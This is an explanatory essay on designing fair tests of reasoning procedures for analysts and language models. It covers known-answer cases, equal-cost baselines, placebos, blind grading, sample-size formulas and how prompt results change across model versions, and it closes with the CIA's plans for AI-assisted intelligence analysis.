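A sound test uses many questions with known answers, and compares people or models that use the procedure with others that put in the same effort without it. Such a test is much faster and cheaper with language models than with analysts, but its result may not apply to the next version of the model.

### Known answers and a fair comparison

Testing a procedure requires cases with known answers, because without them a grader can judge only how convincing a conclusion looks. Researchers can invent a case, like that of the Zuma detainee, use an old case whose outcome is known, or ask about future events and wait. Old cases are risky for testing language models, because the training data may include the outcome. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested prompts for writing Python functions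 on models whose training data ended before the test set was released. They still could not rule out that the training data contained the answers, because the functions came from public code.

When testing a procedure on people, researchers should decide at random who uses it, since better analysts might be more likely to choose it. A person can't solve the same case twice with a fresh mind, but a model normally keeps no memory of earlier runs, so researchers can give it each question both with and without the procedure.

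Researchers also have to check that the two groups worked differently. In the British trial of ACH, most untrained analysts drew a matrix anyway, and few trained ones followed Heuer's scoring rule. Ariel and colleagues found the same problem in tests of chain of thought, where models often reasoned even when asked for the answer alone. When the researchers forced direct answers, the order of which model gained more from reasoning reversed in about one pair in five. They also simulated a team that had the resources for step-by-step reasoning on only a third of its models. If the team chose those models using a comparison that didn't match how it would run its models, it could lose up to 13 points of accuracy per chosen model.

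The main result should include everyone assigned to the procedure, even those who skipped steps, because people who complete every step may just be more careful than the rest.

### Equal cost

Following a procedure usually takes longer than working without one, and the extra time might help by itself. The comparison group should therefore have as much time, or as much computing power if it consists of models. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models, allowing each method up to 20 requests or 10,000 tokens per question. In debate, six copies of a model discussed the question over three rounds, using 18 requests. In a method called Reflexion, the model answered, reviewed its answer and tried again, up to ten times. The plain alternative was a majority vote among 20 separate answers.

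The vote did at least as well as debate and Reflexion on all five sets of questions. Debate looked even worse when the researchers counted tokens instead of requests, so counting requests alone understates how much computation it uses.

An elaborate method can still outperform simpler ones when all use the same amount of compute. In Tree of Thoughts, a model generates several possible next steps, rates them and keeps the most promising. Wang and colleagues tested it on a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. With GPT-4, it did much better than the alternatives because they soon stopped improving, even with more compute. With GPT-3.5, it did worse than voting.

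### Placebos

Even when it takes no more effort than the alternative, a procedure may help for reasons unrelated to its content. Filling in any form might make analysts read the evidence more slowly. To test this, researchers need a placebo, a procedure of the same length without the part that is supposed to help. For ACH, analysts could copy every clue into a table and sort the clues alphabetically.

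Wang and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts by replacing the model's judgements about promising steps with random choices. Accuracy fell steeply, so those judgements helped. Reflexion's reviews were only slightly better than random guessing.

Researchers can also use a placebo to investigate why a procedure does harm. In one test in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model was less accurate after reading several attempted solutions than when it solved the problem afresh. As a placebo, the researchers replaced these attempts with solutions to unrelated problems, of about the same length, and much of the loss remained. Of the 192 wrong answers, 104 matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems. Faults in the original attempts therefore can't explain the whole loss, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a long prompt from that of seeing other answers.

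Good placebos are hard to design. *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a test of how small models repair their own code, used a placebo with the same task and layout as the real prompt but no useful facts. The placebo in the pilot had accidentally destroyed the task too, so almost any real prompt would have looked good by comparison. A placebo may also help more than expected. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) cites research in which meaningless filler improved specially trained models' results on some algorithmic tasks.

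The best design therefore has three groups: one with the procedure, one with the placebo and one with neither. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used this design to test whether written explanations helped two models make correct decisions. The models were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 45.8% with a placebo and 47.9% with a real one. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

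### Scoring the answers

Graders shouldn't know which procedure produced an answer, but a completed matrix reveals it. A program can extract the conclusion and the probability and give graders only those. If the graders are judging the reasoning too, someone has to rewrite all the answers in the same format first.

Marking by computer can also favour one format. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared a simple request for step-by-step reasoning with a set of strict rules on school maths problems. One rule told the model to write "Final Answer:" before its answer, and the marking program looked for that phrase first. If it found neither the phrase nor a boxed answer, it took the last number in the text. An earlier version that always took the last number had misread about 15% of answers. The strict rules could therefore raise a model's score just by making its answers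 easier to find.

Ariel and colleagues dealt with this by also scoring answers on content, regardless of format. Human raters accepted 98.1% of the answers that strict marking had rejected and this method had accepted.

Researchers should decide what counts as a good answer before they adjust the prompt. Otherwise they may gradually relax the criteria to suit what the model can do. *From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science with Humans in the Loop* recommends that two people grade a sample independently, measure how often they agree, and refine the criteria until they agree often enough. They revise the prompt only after that. In one project, about half of a model's answers met the criteria at first, and at least 80% did after two more revisions. Because the researchers had tuned the prompt to reach that figure, they needed new cases to confirm it.

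Accuracy, coherence and robustness need separate scores, because a gain in coherence alone would look like a general improvement in a combined score. To measure robustness, researchers can give a model several versions of each question, varying the wording and adding irrelevant detail or a user who disagrees, and count how many questions it answers correctly in every version.

### How many people or questions?

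Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For two equal groups of people, the number needed in each group is about

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ. The 2.8 comes from the two percentages.

A trial with 25 people per group can reliably detect only large effects, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The British trial of ACH had groups of this size, and their accuracy differed by only 0.43 standard deviations. Reliably detecting an effect of that size takes about 85 people per group. With 25 per group, the chance of detecting it is one in three.

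Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 25 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.57 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.43, any significant result in the right direction will overstate it by at least about a third.

For models, suppose that a scaffold raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. If each condition has its own questions, the number needed per condition is

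2.8² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

If both conditions use the same questions, the researchers can ignore those on which the scaffold makes no difference. Suppose it corrects 10% of all answers and spoils 5%, so that 15% change. The number of questions is then

2.8² × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 470

Smaller improvements take far more questions. The last column of the table again assumes that 15% of answers change.

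| Change in accuracy | Separate questions, per condition | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 80% | 290 | 120 |
| 70% to 75% | 1,250 | 470 |
| 70% to 72% | 8,100 | 2,900 |

Many tests are smaller than this. Wang and colleagues used 100 questions from each set, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Their conclusion about voting is more secure than any single comparison, because it held across several sets and models. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* adds that with fewer than a few hundred questions, the usual formulas tend to make results look much more certain than they are. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, cites a 2020 finding that even standard test sets were too small for many of the effects that papers reported as significant.

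Asking 100 questions ten times each provides weaker evidence than asking 1,000 different questions. The repeats show how much the model's answers vary, but if the 100 questions happen to suit the scaffold, they will suit it every time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for analyzing related answers like these and for comparing two models on shared questions.

Testing many prompts also produces false alarms. If none of 37 prompts has an effect and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to have one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 85%. Researchers can correct for this, but only if they count every prompt they tried.

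Papers on language models often lack basic statistical checks. *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024) examined more than 2,000 papers released between 2020 and 2024. Of those that claimed the best results so far on some task, only about a quarter included a statistical test, and 39% had no section on limitations. GPT-4o labelled the papers, and its labels for statistical tests matched de Wynter's in 89 of 100 sampled papers, so the quarter is approximate. It also covers only papers that claimed a best result, which had fewer tests than the others.

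### Why results on models expire

A result may depend on a single sentence of the prompt. When Ariel and colleagues reworded the sentence asking for the final answer, 13% of pairs of models swapped order when ranked by their gains on school maths. They also ran every condition with 24 random prompt templates and averaged the results, which is a good way to avoid depending on one lucky wording.

Developers also replace their models every few months, and a prompt that helped one version may hinder the next. Rudyk and colleagues tested five ways of prompting on 218 programming tasks, using an older and a newer model from each of three families. Structured prompts helped GPT-4o less than they had helped GPT-3.5, and sometimes made its results worse. Worked examples still helped Qwen2.5 substantially, as they had Qwen2. Results for the Mistral models were mixed, but the newer one was also many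 times larger, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a new version.

Khan reports a more striking reversal, on weaker evidence. GPT-4o scored 97% with the strict rules and 93% with the simple step-by-step prompt, but GPT-5 scored 94.0% with the rules and 96.4% with the simple prompt. The rules forbade outside common sense, which apparently led GPT-5 to misread ordinary English. When told that one phone was "two times older" than another, it calculated that the first phone was three times as old.

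The GPT-4o result rests on 100 problems, and a lead of four could easily be luck. Even if the rules corrected four answers and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided one time in eight. The GPT-5 result comes from 1,317 problems and is unlikely to be chance, but Khan ran each problem only once. The model's label is also odd, since it describes a preview from October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-5 scored exactly the same with the rules as with the question alone, so the rules had stopped helping but did no harm overall.

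A developer who relies on a scaffold should keep the questions used to test it and rerun them whenever the model changes. If a paper doesn't state the exact model version it tested, readers have little idea whether its result still applies. In de Wynter's review, about a quarter of the relevant papers that claimed record results didn't state the version.

### Where models differ from analysts

Rerunning a test on a model costs little. When Wang and colleagues ran Tree of Thoughts on 100 puzzles, their most expensive version cost $160 at 2023 prices, and one with a cheaper model as judge cost $34. A trial in which 170 analysts each spent a day would take 170 working days of their time. Researchers can also give a model the same question a thousand times to measure how much its answers vary, or remove one step of a scaffold at a time to see which steps matter.

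If a procedure helps, developers can train a model to use it, as they did with chain of thought. Analysts can learn it too, but slowly, and some resist even after repeated instruction.

Prompts are so easy to test that a researcher can try hundreds and keep whichever happens to score best. The remedy is to set some questions aside until the end. Ariel and colleagues did this with one of their four question sets. They had found a simple correction that removed much of the disagreement between their two ways of measuring gains in mathematics, but it failed on the questions they had set aside.

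A trial on analysts and a test on a model also support different generalisations. The British trial gave 50 people one problem, so it provides some evidence about other analysts but little about other problems. Testing one model on 1,000 questions gives good evidence of how that model would answer similar questions, but little evidence about other models. A finding about analysts should stay useful for longer, because companies replace their models much faster than human reasoning changes.

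### AI in intelligence analysis

*Benefits and Risks of CIA Moving to AI-Assisted Intelligence Analysis* (QOSHE, April 2026), an opinion column, reports that CIA leaders plan to build AI assistants into the agency's analytic software. The assistants would help draft judgements and test conclusions, among other tasks, and people would review the results. According to the column, the CIA has already run hundreds of AI projects and produced at least one intelligence report with AI assistance.

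Writers in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, want larger changes. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) proposes teams of human experts and AI systems, which it says "deliver more effective responses". Schlickenmaier's *Software-Defined Intelligence* (September 2026) calls for new investments and policies, and warns that the agencies could otherwise become obsolete. Martin's *ai and expertise* describes intelligence itself as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on an agency to observe and interpret the world for them.

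Edmondson, an analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, is more wary. *Judgment Under Tempo* argues that software that rewards speed and easy reading can gradually erode understanding, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. If so, agencies won't notice it in daily work and will need deliberate tests to find it. Edmondson expects analysts to avoid failures by making certain choices explicit, as advocates of structured techniques did.

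The introductions to the three September articles don't mention measuring whether the new ways of working make judgements more accurate. An evaluation may still be planned, since introductions are short and agencies may keep their tests secret. But the case for change again rests on what seems likely to work. Sceptics can also rely on plausibility instead of tests. In the journal's June issue, Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, supports the claim that AI cannot think by pointing out that a language model, if asked, will output a statement that it cannot generate new knowledge, but a model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it can do.

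Testing the assistants will also take more work than testing models alone, because the agencies need to know how well analysts judge when they use one. A scaffold might make a model more accurate without helping analysts, for instance if they trust its wrong answers more. An agency could randomly give some analysts a plain assistant, others an assistant that follows a structured procedure, and the rest none, and then score everyone's forecasts. If each analyst made a single forecast, detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations between any two groups would again take about 85 analysts in each. Fewer would be enough if each analyst made many forecasts.
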